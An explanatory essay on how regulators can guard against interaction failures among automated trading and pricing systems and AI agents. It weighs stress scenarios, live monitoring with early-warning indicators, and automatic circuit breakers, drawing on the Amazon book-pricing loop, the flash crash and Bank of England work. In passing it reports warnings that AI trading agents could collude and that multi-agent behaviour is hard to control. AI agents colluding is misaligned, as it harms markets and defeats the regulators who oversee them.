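# Real-time monitoring and early-warning indicators as alternatives to stress scenarios

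## Stress scenarios, live monitoring and interaction failures

People who look after a large system, such as a country's banks or its power grid, can prepare for failure by imagining a bad event and working out its effects, or by measuring the system as it runs and acting when the measurements look abnormal. Most do some of each. The balance matters more now that companies hand decisions to software that acts without waiting for a person, because these programs can interact and cause harm that nobody had thought to imagine.

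A *stress scenario* is a hypothetical bad event, written in advance, against which someone tests a firm, a sector or a whole system. A *stress test* is the exercise that calculates or plays out the scenario's effects. The Bank of England, the UK's central bank, is running one that starts from a "severe but plausible" global supply and geopolitical shock that causes a deep recession, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). It traces how the shock would pass through private markets (loans and company stakes that do not trade on a public exchange) to asset managers, investors and banks, and how it would affect the supply of credit. It is only the second UK exercise to treat the system as a whole, instead of following the usual method of testing banks and insurers one at a time.

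A bank that runs a stress test alone has to assume how everyone else will behave. *Agents of change* (2026), a speech by Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, explains that the system-wide exercises run in several rounds and focus on what participants do as they learn of each other's actions. For example, a fund that planned to sell can discover that others planned to sell too.

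An *early-warning indicator* is a measured quantity meant to change before a failure, early enough to act on. A *coincident indicator* changes only as the failure happens. A ship's barometer is an early-warning indicator of a storm because it falls hours beforehand, while the wind gauge is a coincident one. A *circuit breaker* is a rule that automatically pauses or limits activity when a measured quantity crosses a set threshold. For example, a stock exchange may halt trading after an index falls by a fixed percentage.

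### Interaction failures

An *interaction failure* is a harmful outcome that several systems produce by acting on one another, though each works as its owner intended. There is no broken part for an engineer to find and fix, as there is when a bank's payment software crashes and its customers cannot pay their rent, even though the harm from such a crash may also spread widely. The flash crash of 2010, when US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within minutes, and the Iberian blackout of 2025 both involved automatic systems reacting to one another. Neither event required anything that people would now call AI.

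Researchers who study AI agents (AI systems that take actions to carry out tasks, with little or no human approval of each step) use a broader category, *multi-agent risks*. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) defines these as hazards that emerge when several agents interact. Some of them are absent when the agents work alone, so safety tests on single agents cannot predict them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts the failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The broader category also includes cascades that begin with one agent's error, which the strict definition of an interaction failure excludes. The distinction is blurry in practice because a small fault can start a problem that equipment working correctly then spreads much further.

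In November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which oversees the stability of the UK financial system, considered what happens when AI agents at different institutions respond to similar information. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments and leave firms and regulators less time to respond. This interaction failure could occur even where each system operates according to its intended objectives. The committee wrote in the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that recent incidents had further illustrated how hard it is to align and control both individual agents and "multi-agent dynamics".

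Adoption figures can overstate how far finance has handed over its decisions to AI. In a survey published in October 2026 by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, 80% of the firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents. Only 105 firms answered in full, and The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the results describe those firms rather than the sector. Most of the agents support decisions that a person still makes. Business Quarter reports that 46% of firms had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, even counting planned deployments, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England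 And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The Financial Policy Committee regards the use of agents in systemically important functions as limited for now.

In finance, the worry is mostly about future risks. *The Mills Review*, which the FCA published, describes risks shifting from harm within a single firm towards system-wide harm as AI moves from recommending to acting. Members of a panel of industry and academic experts noted, in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), that speed, autonomy and shared dependencies can lead to correlated failures within and between firms even where the underlying models differ. The survey gives some idea of how much firms depend on the same suppliers. The three largest suppliers of AI models accounted for 54% of the supplier relationships that firms reported, and the three largest cloud and computing suppliers for 79%.

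Breeden thinks that relying on a person to approve every agent action, the obvious safeguard, is "unlikely to be realistic". Without that person, the important question is how much time people have to act between the first sign of trouble and the damage. A case much smaller than a banking system can show what determines that time.

### The $23.7 million textbook

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at Berkeley went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook by Peter Lawrence. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen assumed it was a joke until he reloaded the page the next day and found that both new copies had gone up in price. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, his account of the episode, describes how he kept watching the prices until he worked out the pattern.

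Two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, used software to set their prices. Once a day profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, which made its copy slightly cheaper. Some hours later bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen's preferred explanation for the higher price is that bordeebook did not have the book. It would have had to buy profnath's copy to fill an order, so it needed a margin, and it hoped some buyers would pay extra because it had a better record of customer feedback. Pricing rules like these were ordinary on the site. *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies* (Hern, 2012) quotes a Financial Times report that sellers could use third-party software to keep a price, for example, always $1 below a rival's.

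Taken singly, each rule is reasonable enough. Against a rival whose price stands still, either program makes one adjustment and stops. Against each other they never stop. A full round multiplies both prices by

*k* = 0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

which is a rise of nearly 27%, and after *n* rounds a price that began at *p* stands at *p* × *k*ⁿ. Everything depends on whether *k* is above or below 1. Had profnath undercut its rival by 22% instead of 0.17%, *k* would have fallen just below 1 and the same two programs would have walked the price down towards nothing.

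The dearer copy peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The published figures fit the formula closely: ten rounds from $1,730,045.91 bring profnath's copy to about $18.65 million, and 1.270589 times that is the peak. At one round a day, Eisen's laboratory had therefore come upon the loop about ten days before the top. Nobody recorded where the climb began. If it began at $100, the number of rounds is

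*n* = ln(236,987) ÷ ln(1.2684) ≈ 12.376 ÷ 0.2378 ≈ 52

The same two rules reach the same final price after 52 rounds, whether those rounds take a little over seven weeks at one a day or less than a minute at one a second.

On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. Eisen attributes the drop to somebody finally noticing, and The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) identifies that somebody as profnath. Bordeebook's new price was again 1.270589 times profnath's, so its program was evidently still following its old rule. If profnath's program was too, the prices would start climbing again.

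This is a toy case with two fixed rules, which makes it simple enough to time exactly. Nobody seems to have bought the book at the inflated price. Eisen notes that stranger things could happen with more than two sellers, and that an observer would find them harder to untangle.

### Lead time and response time

*Lead time* is the time between a usable signal and serious harm. *Response time* is the time needed to detect the signal, decide what to do and make the action take effect. A warning is useful only if

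lead time > detection + decision + action

Suppose an owner sets an alarm for when the textbook's price reaches $1,000, and serious harm begins at $100,000. From a start of $100, the price passes $1,000 in the tenth round and $100,000 in the thirtieth, so the lead time is 20 rounds. The owner checks for alarms every morning, needs an hour to work out what is going on, and then ten minutes to change the price, so responding takes just over 25 hours in the worst case.

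At one round a day, the owner has 20 days to act, so a slow response is still in time. At one round an hour, the owner has 20 hours, and the outcome depends on what time of day the alarm sounds. At one round a second, the owner has 20 seconds, and even someone who watched the screen constantly would fail, because the hour of thinking is 180 times too long. This last case is *machine speed*, meaning interaction so fast that harm can occur before a person can read an alarm and act.

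A more sensitive alarm would hardly help there. Even one that went off in the first round would add only nine seconds, and it would presumably also go off at many harmless price changes.

The price of the book is a coincident indicator, since it moves only as the loop runs. Such an indicator is adequate when the failure is slow, as it was here at one round a day. The quantity *k* would have served as a true early-warning indicator, with as much lead time as anyone liked, because it is above 1 before any price has moved. But to calculate it in advance, someone had to know both pricing rules and think of multiplying their factors, and as far as Eisen could tell, neither seller was paying careful attention even to what its own program did. Eisen could work out both factors from outside only because he watched the programs take turns over several days. At machine speed, those turns would have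 been over before he could reload the page.

### Three jobs that go by the name of monitoring

People use the word "monitoring" for three jobs, and each changes a different part of the comparison between lead time and response time.

*Predicting* a failure means finding a signal before the failure has begun, which lengthens the lead time. In the bookshop it would have meant calculating *k*. Some of Breeden's hopes for AI are about prediction. She suggests that central banks could combine many kinds of data to generate scenarios of how present conditions might go wrong, perhaps with a "digital twin", a working computer model of the financial system in which simulated participants interact. Her suggestion also shows that prediction and scenario-writing overlap.

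*Detecting* a failure means recognising one that is already under way, as with the alarm at $1,000. Good detection shortens the first part of the response time but not the other two. For the booksellers, detection was almost the whole problem, because the decision was easy once somebody had looked at the price.

*Triggering* a response means connecting the measurement directly to an action, as a circuit breaker does, so that nobody has to decide anything at the time. The two pricing programs had no "sanity check", as Eisen puts it. A simple price ceiling would have stopped the climb however fast it was, without any knowledge of the other seller's rule. Somebody would still have had to choose the ceiling beforehand, and a ceiling of $1,000 would also block the honest sale of a rare book worth $2,000. The members of the Bank's consortium thought firms might need predefined circuit breakers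 for certain higher-risk uses of AI.

A monitoring system can be good at predicting, detecting or stopping failures and bad at the other two. A smoke detector, for example, detects fires but can't predict them, and it can't put them out unless it is connected to a sprinkler. When an official or a company promises to monitor AI agents, it helps to ask which of the three they mean and whether they expect to have seconds or weeks to do it.

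### Three positions

In practice, authorities combine methods. The Bank plans to include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 test of how firms would cope with cyber attacks and disrupted services (Business Quarter, *Bank plans frontier AI stress test*, 2026). AI turmoil is one of several options for its next system-wide exercise, but Claims Journal was told in October that no decision had been made. Breeden's speech includes a role for observing and containing what agents do, scenario analysis, and market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches.

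People disagree about what to rely on when an interaction failure occurs. Advocates of live monitoring argue that nobody can foresee such failures, so it is better to watch the running system and catch them as they form. Advocates of scenarios reply that monitoring can't detect a failure until someone has worked out what could go wrong and therefore what to measure. Advocates of automatic brakes and slower systems argue that people can't act on a warning or a plan in time when systems run at machine speed, so protection has to come from limits that take effect automatically and a pace that leaves time to respond.

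## The case for live monitoring over foresight

The first reason to monitor a running system is that it can contain too many interactions for anyone to write a stress scenario for each. Twenty trading programs form 190 pairs and 1,048,555 groups of two or more, and how any group behaves may depend on the state of the market that day. The count overstates the difficulty, since many groups would fail in the same way, such as by all selling at once, and one scenario could cover them. But somebody has to think of that failure first, and neither bookseller seems to have anticipated theirs, even with only one pair to consider.

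Real markets are harder to survey because, as Leinweber (2011) wrote in *Why we still can’t prevent flash crashes* ten months after the flash crash, electronic markets "were not designed — they just happened". Leinweber, who had founded a centre for financial technology at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, wanted regulators to be able to tell whether exchanges had become prone to interaction failures. Regulators were far from able to do this. Investigators needed many months to make progress on a single incident, and they could not simulate possible ones.

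Any list of interactions would also go out of date. A trading firm rewrites its programs when a rival's start to beat them, but a scenario written last year is based on last year's programs. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect a similar problem in markets where AI agents trade with one another. Each agent's behaviour can change how the others behave, so the system may no longer work as it did when it was studied last month.

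A scenario depends on its author's assumptions about how the parts of a system will behave, so measuring the live system can reveal links that the scenario leaves out. Haldane (2014) provides an example in *Managing global finance as a system*, a speech he gave as the Bank of England's chief economist. The International Monetary Fund centred its surveillance of the world's monetary system on consultations with one country at a time. Haldane grouped correlations between asset prices first by country and then by type of asset. Similar assets in different countries moved together far more than different assets in the same country did, perhaps because global asset managers choose by type of asset. Someone who wrote scenarios country by country would have missed the stronger link.

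### A map of money and a yellow light

Haldane argued more broadly that making each bank safe does not make the system safe. Links between institutions spread small losses thinly enough for everyone to bear, but they also pass on large ones. In a simulated network he showed, a big enough shock made a stable system unstable, and the change was sharper when firms were more closely connected, so somebody has to watch the whole network.

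Haldane described his answer as a dream, "futuristic, but realistic". An official would sit in a Star Trek chair before a bank of monitors and track the flow of funds around the world in close to real time, much as forecasters track the weather. The IMF would look after the centrepiece, a map of financial flows that showed how trouble in one place spilled into another. Two years later Haldane and nine co-authors, among them ecologists and an epidemiologist, proposed something similar in the journal *Science*. Their paper, *Complexity theory and financial regulation* (Battiston, Farmer and colleagues, 2016), called it an online dashboard.

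Both proposals leave open what an official would do on seeing something alarming. Bethel, Leinweber and colleagues at Berkeley made a more specific proposal in *Federal Market Information Technology in the Post Flash Crash Era*. After the flash crash, US regulators had introduced circuit breakers that stop trading in a single share when its price moves too far. The Berkeley group thought these too blunt, because a sudden halt in one market can disrupt others. They preferred an equivalent of the yellow light in motor racing, which slows the cars without stopping the race. Live indicators would detect hazardous conditions, an expert could check a warning against similar past episodes, and regulators would then slow trading.

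One of the two indicators they tried measures how trading in a share divides among exchanges. For each five-minute window, the researchers took each exchange's fraction *s* of the volume, squared it and added up the squares:

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

*H* is 1 if all the trading happens on one exchange and 0.2 if five exchanges share it equally. The researchers called a value abnormal when it was more than a chosen number of standard deviations from its average over the preceding hour. The other indicator, VPIN, measures the imbalance between buying and selling.

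On the day of the crash, both indicators jumped for the consulting company Accenture at 13:35, about 70 minutes before its shares traded at one cent. According to Leinweber, the fall from $40 took three seconds. An alarm on the price would have come too late for anyone to act, but 70 minutes is enough time to meet and discuss a response. VPIN was also high for Hewlett-Packard about an hour beforehand.

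There are several reasons to doubt that anyone would have had those 70 minutes of warning. The researchers chose these indicators because others had already found that they behaved oddly before this crash, so finding the same pattern in individual shares is weak evidence that they would give warning of the next one. The jump at 13:35 may also simply reflect a single trade of 470,300 Accenture shares at 13:36:07, nearly a tenth of a normal day's volume. Bethel and colleagues acknowledge that they still had to examine the trade's effect. Finally, nobody could have calculated their version of VPIN that afternoon, because its final values required the complete set of trades.

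The exchange indicator also produced warnings very often. In April 2010, the month before the crash, it gave 298,956 potential warnings for the shares in the S&P 500 index, or about 28 per share per trading day. A trading day contains only 78 five-minute windows. The researchers called their work preliminary and planned to develop ways to sort true warnings from false ones.

### The argument as a set of premises

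The monitoring argument needs five premises. Three are about the world:

1. Some interaction failures take a form that nobody will have written down beforehand.
2. These failures change something measurable before they do serious harm.
3. People can measure that change while the system is running, and can tell it from ordinary variation.

The other two are about institutions:

4. Somebody can see data from the whole system, and is looking.
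5. That somebody has the authority to act, and can act within the lead time.

If all five hold, monitoring will catch some failures that scenarios miss. Failing any one of them, it won't.

The premise about unforeseen forms is probably the easiest to accept, and researchers on AI agents accept it readily. In *Looking Forward*, a book chapter on the reliability of such agents, Xing and Lin (2025) argue that some behaviours of groups of agents appear only at scale, "during real-time simulation or deployment", so they are hard to find during development. Their reasons are general. Small changes can grow into large ones, and each agent acts on its own limited view. An experiment in which a group of agents passed its tests and then failed in use would be stronger support, but the chapter's discussion of these behaviours doesn't include one. Xing and Lin want live monitoring that tracks agents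 individually and as a group, and can interrupt them when something looks wrong.

It is less certain whether failures give signals. Battiston and colleagues argue that major collapses often follow a gradual, unnoticed loss of resilience, which allows a small disruption to bring down the system. They allow that chance events may have set off some financial collapses, but think processes inside the system were more often involved. Monitoring is of little help when a sudden outside shock hits a healthy system.

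Measurement has become much faster. The Berkeley researchers cut the time to calculate VPIN for Accenture from 142 seconds to 0.4 by storing the data more efficiently. Two years later, HPCwire's *Research Described at XSEDE13 Promises Fast Analysis of Markets* (2013) reported work on supercomputers that would let authorities analyse market changes in minutes instead of hours or days. But fast calculation doesn't help if the records are wrong. On the afternoon of the flash crash, some Apple shares sold for $100,000 each. Four such trades are spread over 20 minutes in one standard dataset but fall within the same second in another, and only two appear in the official report. A 20-minute discrepancy would use up more than a quarter of a 70-minute warning.

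Advocates pay less attention to the institutional premises, which look weaker. Banks keep many of their dealings with one another confidential, and Battiston and colleagues say that public information does not allow a reliable estimate of system-wide risk. They think it would help a good deal if banks published just the number of other banks they are connected to, without naming them. The problem may be worse for AI agents. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the agents may belong to many different people and organisations, so perhaps no single party can see the state of the whole system.

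Even someone who sees the signal may lack the authority or time to do anything useful. WatersTechnology's *Brownouts Over Blackouts*, a trade-press report on the Berkeley proposal, described regulators as unlikely to scrap their circuit breakers for it. It suggested that individual firms might use the indicators to tell when a breaker was about to trip. Those firms might do best to sell before the halt, and their selling could trigger it sooner.

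Slowing the market has drawbacks. The UK Government's *Minimum resting times vs. call markets and circuit breakers* reports the view that slower trading does not fix the imbalance between buyers and sellers that led to the flash crash. Traders may also move to an exchange that hasn't slowed down, so the exchanges would have to coordinate.

### Replacing scenarios or adding to them

One conclusion from these arguments is that monitoring catches failures that stress scenarios miss, so authorities need both. The stronger conclusion that monitoring can replace scenarios also requires that people can choose what to measure, where to set the alarm and how to respond without imagining any particular failure.

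None of the advocates above argues that monitoring should replace stress scenarios. Haldane wanted his map to run simulations and stress tests as well, to help find the cliff edges before anyone reached them. Battiston and colleagues offer their tools as a "complement" to existing economic models, and their dashboard would also run stress tests. The Berkeley researchers wanted to replace only the on/off circuit breaker, and they hoped for realistic market simulations to test their indicators on. Leinweber complained about the lack of simulations because he wanted them.

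Writers on AI agents are even further from the strong claim. Xing and Lin say that some behaviours appear in large simulations as well as in deployment, so a large enough simulation might reveal them. They also want fallback plans and ways to return a system to an earlier safe state, which people have to prepare in advance. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that guardrails must be in place beforehand, because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant and live human oversight "will often be impossible". They share the monitoring school's doubts about foresight, but their conclusion is closer to that of the advocates of automatic limits.

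The practical disagreement is over how much emphasis to put on monitoring relative to scenarios. An authority with a limited budget has to decide whether its next analyst should improve the data feed or write another scenario. The weak claim is a reason to spend something on the data feed, but it doesn't show how much.

### Knowing what to measure

Advocates of scenarios object that people must already have some failure in mind when they choose what to measure. The comparisons that advocates of monitoring favour tend to support this objection. In *Modern Financial Markets and Data Intensive Science*, a set of slides for a committee that advised the US futures regulator, Bethel and Leinweber (2011) contrasted accident investigators, who study a crash afterwards, with the aviation authority, which monitors flights as they happen. But air traffic controllers know before any flight takes off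 that two aircraft on converging paths are a danger to look for.

Supporters of monitoring reply that some warning signs are common to many kinds of system. According to Battiston and colleagues, as these systems lose resilience, their parts begin to move together, their fluctuations become larger and more lopsided, and their state at each moment becomes more like their state the moment before. This last change can happen because the system is recovering more slowly from small disturbances. Theorists predicted these signs mathematically, and experimenters then found them in real systems, including living ones. If the signs also appear in markets, a regulator could use them to detect a loss of resilience whatever its cause.

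Their financial example is a study of lending between Dutch banks from 1998 to 2009. The researchers counted pairs of banks that were each other's debtor and creditor at the same time. The raw count says little, so they compared it with the number that they would expect in a random network:

*z* = (observed pairs − expected pairs) ÷ standard deviation of the random network

A *z* between about −3 and 3 is unremarkable. The expected value depends on how the random network is built. When the researchers fixed only the total number of links, *z* changed abruptly in 2008, when the crisis had already begun. When they also matched each bank's actual number of connections, *z* drifted away from normal between 2005 and 2007, and the first warning came three years before the crisis.

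This is a good reply to the objection in its simplest form, because counting pairs of banks doesn't require anyone to imagine a mortgage crisis. It is weaker evidence that a regulator would have had three years' warning. The same data gave an early or a late signal depending on the comparison, and the researchers made the comparison after the crisis, for one country. A regulator in 2005 would have needed to know which version of "normal" to trust. Even the better version showed only that the network was changing, not which bank was in danger or what to do about it. A thermometer has the same limitation, but doctors know what a normal temperature is because they have measured many healthy people.

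Generic signals can also fail because people change their behaviour, an objection that advocates of monitoring raise against scenarios. If a regulator publishes a warning indicator, banks will react to it, and the old relationship between the indicator and a crisis may break down. Economists call this the Lucas critique. Battiston and colleagues answer that it doesn't apply when only regulators know the indicator, or when the aim is to build better barriers against contagion. But the indicator would be hard to keep secret, because traders would learn something about what the regulator was watching each time it acted.

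## The case that scenarios must come first

Advocates of scenarios think that foresight has to guide a regulator's choice of indicator, whether or not the indicator is kept secret. They think foresight is also needed to prepare a response, build reserves and decide which reading should set off an alarm. A British dispute in 2026 is a useful test of their arguments, because the Bank of England had to explain which AI risks it was studying in advance and which it was only watching.

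### The dispute over "wait and see"

In January 2026 the UK's Treasury Committee, a group of MPs that scrutinises the finance ministry and the financial regulators, published *Artificial intelligence in financial services*. The committee accused the authorities of taking a risky "wait and see" approach to AI. It wanted the Bank of England and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests so that firms would be better prepared for AI-driven market shocks.

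The Treasury, the FCA and the Bank all rejected the accusation, according to FIN's *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026). They replied that existing rules already covered AI and that they would intervene in proportion to the risk. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, agreed that stress tests were valuable, but she did not promise a dedicated AI test. She described three projects:

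- Scenario analysis of how investment in AI and its adoption could affect the economy and the main financial markets. The results will feed into the Bank's wider stress tests. In July the Bank published a framework for monitoring these effects.
- Cyber and operational tests that include AI, which examine whether firms can withstand and recover from disruption. A taskforce of firms and authorities has published two scenarios in which attackers use new AI technologies. The Bank's own 2027 test has no results yet. Business Quarter reports that the Bank is also preparing an exercise on how authorities would coordinate during simultaneous cyber incidents.
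- Simulations of *herding*, in which many AI agents make similar trades at about the same time.

Only the herding project is about interaction failures. AI companies' shares could crash without any AI agents trading them, and a cyber attack involves somebody who intends harm.

The Bank is studying herding with two partners, the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market with two kinds of portfolio manager. One kind follows fixed rules, and the other uses a large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind chatbots. The researchers will compare how the two kinds divide their money between assets, and look for conditions that make the LLM managers' decisions more or less alike. They also plan to stress the market and test interventions. Breeden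 has suggested one intervention, writing public policy aims into the agents' objectives.

In June 2026 the BIS listed the project as ongoing and promised a working prototype and a report, but gave no results. Even good results may reveal little about failures at machine speed, because choosing a portfolio is usually slower than the trading in the flash crash. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, has warned that trading agents could also collude. The aims that the BIS lists concentrate on correlated behaviour and do not include collusion.

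The Bank of England relies on monitoring to track the pace of AI adoption, through a survey every two years, meetings with firms and conversations with people in the markets. Its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) reports little evidence that firms used advanced AI for core decisions such as lending or trading. Firms thought the systems too unpredictable to be worth the risk. But the committee judged that adoption could accelerate significantly, and Breeden wrote that the Bank "will not hesitate to act when justified".

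This falls well short of the real-time monitoring Haldane described, because the Bank is tracking what firms use AI for, not how their agents affect one another from minute to minute. The survey is also an imprecise measure of change. In 2026, 86% of respondents used AI, up from 75% in 2024, but The Legal 500 warns that both the group of firms and the scope of the questions had changed. The gap between surveys gives the MPs' complaint its strongest support. If adoption rises sharply just after one survey, the Bank may not find out until the next, two years later, unless its conversations with firms reveal the change sooner.

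### Choosing the sensors

Even this monitoring began with a list of things that could go wrong. In April 2025 the Financial Policy Committee named four areas of concern: AI in the core decisions of banks and insurers, AI in financial markets, failures at AI suppliers, and cyber attacks. Nobody would count how many firms rent models from the same supplier unless they already worried that the supplier might fail or that its models might make the firms act alike.

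Authorities may not yet have the tools they need to monitor AI agents in markets. In its July *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England treated it as an open question whether regulators have the "visibility, indicators, and intervention mechanisms" to contain the agents' collective behaviour. Project Logos may supply some of the indicators, since the BIS lists metrics among the project's planned outputs. If it does, researchers will have learned what to measure by first simulating the failure.

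Scenarios can also help people interpret a measurement they already have. By late March 2026, war in the Middle East had pushed the oil price more than 60% above its earlier level. An official could not tell from that number alone whether British banks were in danger. But the Bank of England's 2025 stress test had included a sharp rise in energy prices together with a severe recession, and its results suggested that banks could keep lending through both. The Financial Policy Committee could therefore note that actual prices had moved less than those in the scenario, and judge that the banks still had room to cope.

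### Preparing the response

A warning is of little use unless somebody has prepared a response. Suppose an attack stops payments at three banks and the authorities know within a minute. They still have to agree who is in charge, whether to disconnect the banks from everyone else, and how customers will get their money. If nobody has settled these questions beforehand, fast detection does little to limit the damage.

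Some of the answers also require equipment. Breeden has asked whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions during a disruption, and whether important firms should be able to rebuild their core systems from nothing. Either would need compatible records, agreements and a lot of testing, and firms that began this work only when a warning came on the morning of the attack would be starting far too late.

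Preparation may also make the failure smaller. The Financial Policy Committee wants firms to include sudden price falls in their own stress tests, partly so that their reactions don't amplify a shock. For example, a fund that has already arranged emergency borrowing has less need to sell when prices fall, so it does less to push them down further.

### Reserves that take years to build

A response may depend on something that nobody can get quickly, however early the warning. Bank capital, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything, is the clearest example. Suppose a bank has £10 billion of capital against £100 billion of loans, a ratio of 10%, and an alarm convinces it that it needs 12%. It could find another £2 billion. If it keeps £1 billion of profit a year, that takes two years, and investors who have heard the same alarm will charge a lot to provide the money sooner. Otherwise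 it has to shrink its loans to

£10 billion ÷ 0.12 ≈ £83 billion

which means cutting about £17 billion of lending. One bank can probably do this without much harm. If every bank does it at once, businesses can't renew their loans and some of them fail, which causes the losses that the banks were afraid of. The warning would have set off an interaction failure of its own.

The Financial Policy Committee therefore makes banks hold a reserve, the *countercyclical capital buffer*, in ordinary times, which it can release in bad times. It has kept the buffer at 2% of banks' UK lending, adjusted for risk. But reserves are expensive to hold while nothing is going wrong, and a general sense of danger doesn't guarantee that anyone will add to them. In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that global risks had intensified. On the same day, Milliken and Seers reported in *Bank of England sees growing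 financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, it set out plans to lower capital requirements for more domestically focused lenders.

Legal powers can be slow too. British regulators can oversee a technology supplier directly once the Treasury has designated it a "critical third party". They published the final rules in November 2024. When Breeden wrote to the MPs some 16 months later, the Treasury had not designated any suppliers and was still gathering evidence. The MPs wanted it to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. Governments can pass laws faster in an emergency, but this still takes days.

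The best recent evidence for building reserves early comes from pension funds. Many British pension schemes use *liability-driven investment* (LDI) funds, which hold government bonds partly with borrowed money. When bond prices fell in autumn 2022, the funds sold bonds to raise the cash they needed, which pushed prices down further. The selling was concentrated in one week and overwhelmed the market. Regulators then required the funds to keep larger reserves of cash and easily sold assets, and to be ready to use them. The funds held up when bond prices fell again after war broke out in the Middle East in 2026.

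This was an easier test of the reserves than the 2022 crisis. Long-term interest rates rose by less, and investors outside the banks had to find about £0.4 billion to cover losses on interest-rate contracts in the first days of the war, compared with around £13 billion in 2022. The regulators also set the new requirements after the funds had failed once, rather than by imagining the failure in advance. So the episode supports holding reserves before a warning more than working out scenarios.

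### Failures with no past

Suppose 20 funds use AI agents, each instructed to sell government bonds if the price falls by 5% in a week. In ordinary weeks the agents trade for unrelated reasons, so a regulator who measures how closely their trades match won't detect the shared instruction until prices fall by 5% and all 20 agents sell. With a stress test, the regulator could find the problem in an afternoon by asking each fund what its agent would do after such a fall. If the funds don't know, because an LLM makes the decision afresh each time, someone can test copies of the agents in a simulated market.

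The strongest argument for scenarios is probably that people can use them to ask about conditions a system has never been in, which monitoring cannot record.

The lack of past failures also makes it hard to set an alarm. The *false alarm rate* is the share of uneventful periods in which an indicator nevertheless signals, and a regulator can estimate it from quiet data. It also needs to know what share of failures the alarm would catch, and without any failures that share is

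failures caught ÷ failures that happened = 0 ÷ 0

The regulator could set the alarm to sound on only 1% of quiet days and still have no idea whether it would catch anything.

A record without failures is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If every trading day has the same chance *p* of a failure, the chance of a 250-day trading year without one is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰. When *p* is 1.2%, or an average of three failures a year, that chance is still about 5%. And *p* is unlikely to stay the same as firms hand more decisions to agents.

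Simulations can supply the missing failures, but their realism is uncertain. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) simulates a stock market in which LLM agents with different strategies, information and wealth trade against one another. The agents consistently followed their assigned strategies. This makes experiments easier to control, but it also suggests that the amount of herding will depend on researchers' instructions. An alarm that works on simulated failures may not work on funds that instruct their agents differently.

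### Preparing without naming a cause

Advocates of monitoring can reply that people can prepare without assuming a particular cause. A hospital with spare beds can treat victims of a train crash or a flu epidemic. The Bank describes its 2% buffer as protection against "unexpected future shocks". Regulators required the LDI reserves after a crisis that began with a tax-cutting budget, and the funds had them when a war caused the next shock.

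The reply works well for reserves, up to a point. Even under it, the reserves have to exist before the warning, and somebody still has to decide how large they should be and who should hold them. Spare capital in the banks would not by itself have given pension funds the cash they needed within a week. The LDI funds have to be ready for very severe stress in the government bond market, which is a scenario without a cause, since it specifies a market and a severity.

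Prepared responses often work for several causes. A bank that can rebuild its core systems can do so after a cyber attack or a faulty software update. But some responses depend on knowing the cause. Lending to funds helps if they are selling because they have run out of cash, but does little if their agents are selling because they have all interpreted the same news in the same way.

The reply is less convincing about sensors. A regulator can measure harm without a theory of what causes it, for instance by tracking the gap between the prices at which traders will buy and sell, which widens when a market is working badly. But this is a coincident indicator, which shows harm only as it happens. For earlier warning, the regulator has to measure something earlier in the chain of events, which means guessing what that chain is. The generic warning signs that Battiston and colleagues describe would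 avoid this trade-off if they work in markets.

Being ready for any cause does not help a regulator calibrate an alarm for a failure that has never happened, but near misses might. The FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses, according to The Legal 500. If several agents started selling together and then stopped, regulators could learn from it without a crisis. However, each firm sees mainly what its own agent did, so it may not realise there was anything to report.

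## The case for automatic brakes and slower systems

A firm can study a near miss for weeks, but a failure at machine speed may be over before anyone knows it has begun. *The race to zero* (Haldane, 2011) describes a US trading firm that became insolvent within 16 seconds in 2003 after an employee accidentally turned on an algorithm. The firm took 47 minutes to realise it had gone bust, about 176 times as long as the damage itself took. This was one firm's mistake and not an interaction failure, but the comparison of times still applies.

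An alarm in the first second would have left 15 seconds for someone to hear it, find the algorithm and turn it off. A preset limit on how much the firm's software could trade in a minute might have saved the firm without anyone having to act. Advocates of automatic brakes and slower systems want this kind of protection wherever harm can happen faster than people can react.

### Perrow's argument

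The general argument grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that two properties make a system prone to disaster. One is *interactive complexity*, which means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't immediately see or understand. The other is *tight coupling*, which means that there is so little slack between parts that a change in one quickly affects the rest.

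Perrow concluded that serious accidents are inevitable, and in that sense normal, in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In such systems, small failures combine unexpectedly and spread before the operators have worked out what is happening. A university is complex, but most of its unexpected problems can wait, while a dam is tightly coupled but works simply enough for engineers to know what to watch.

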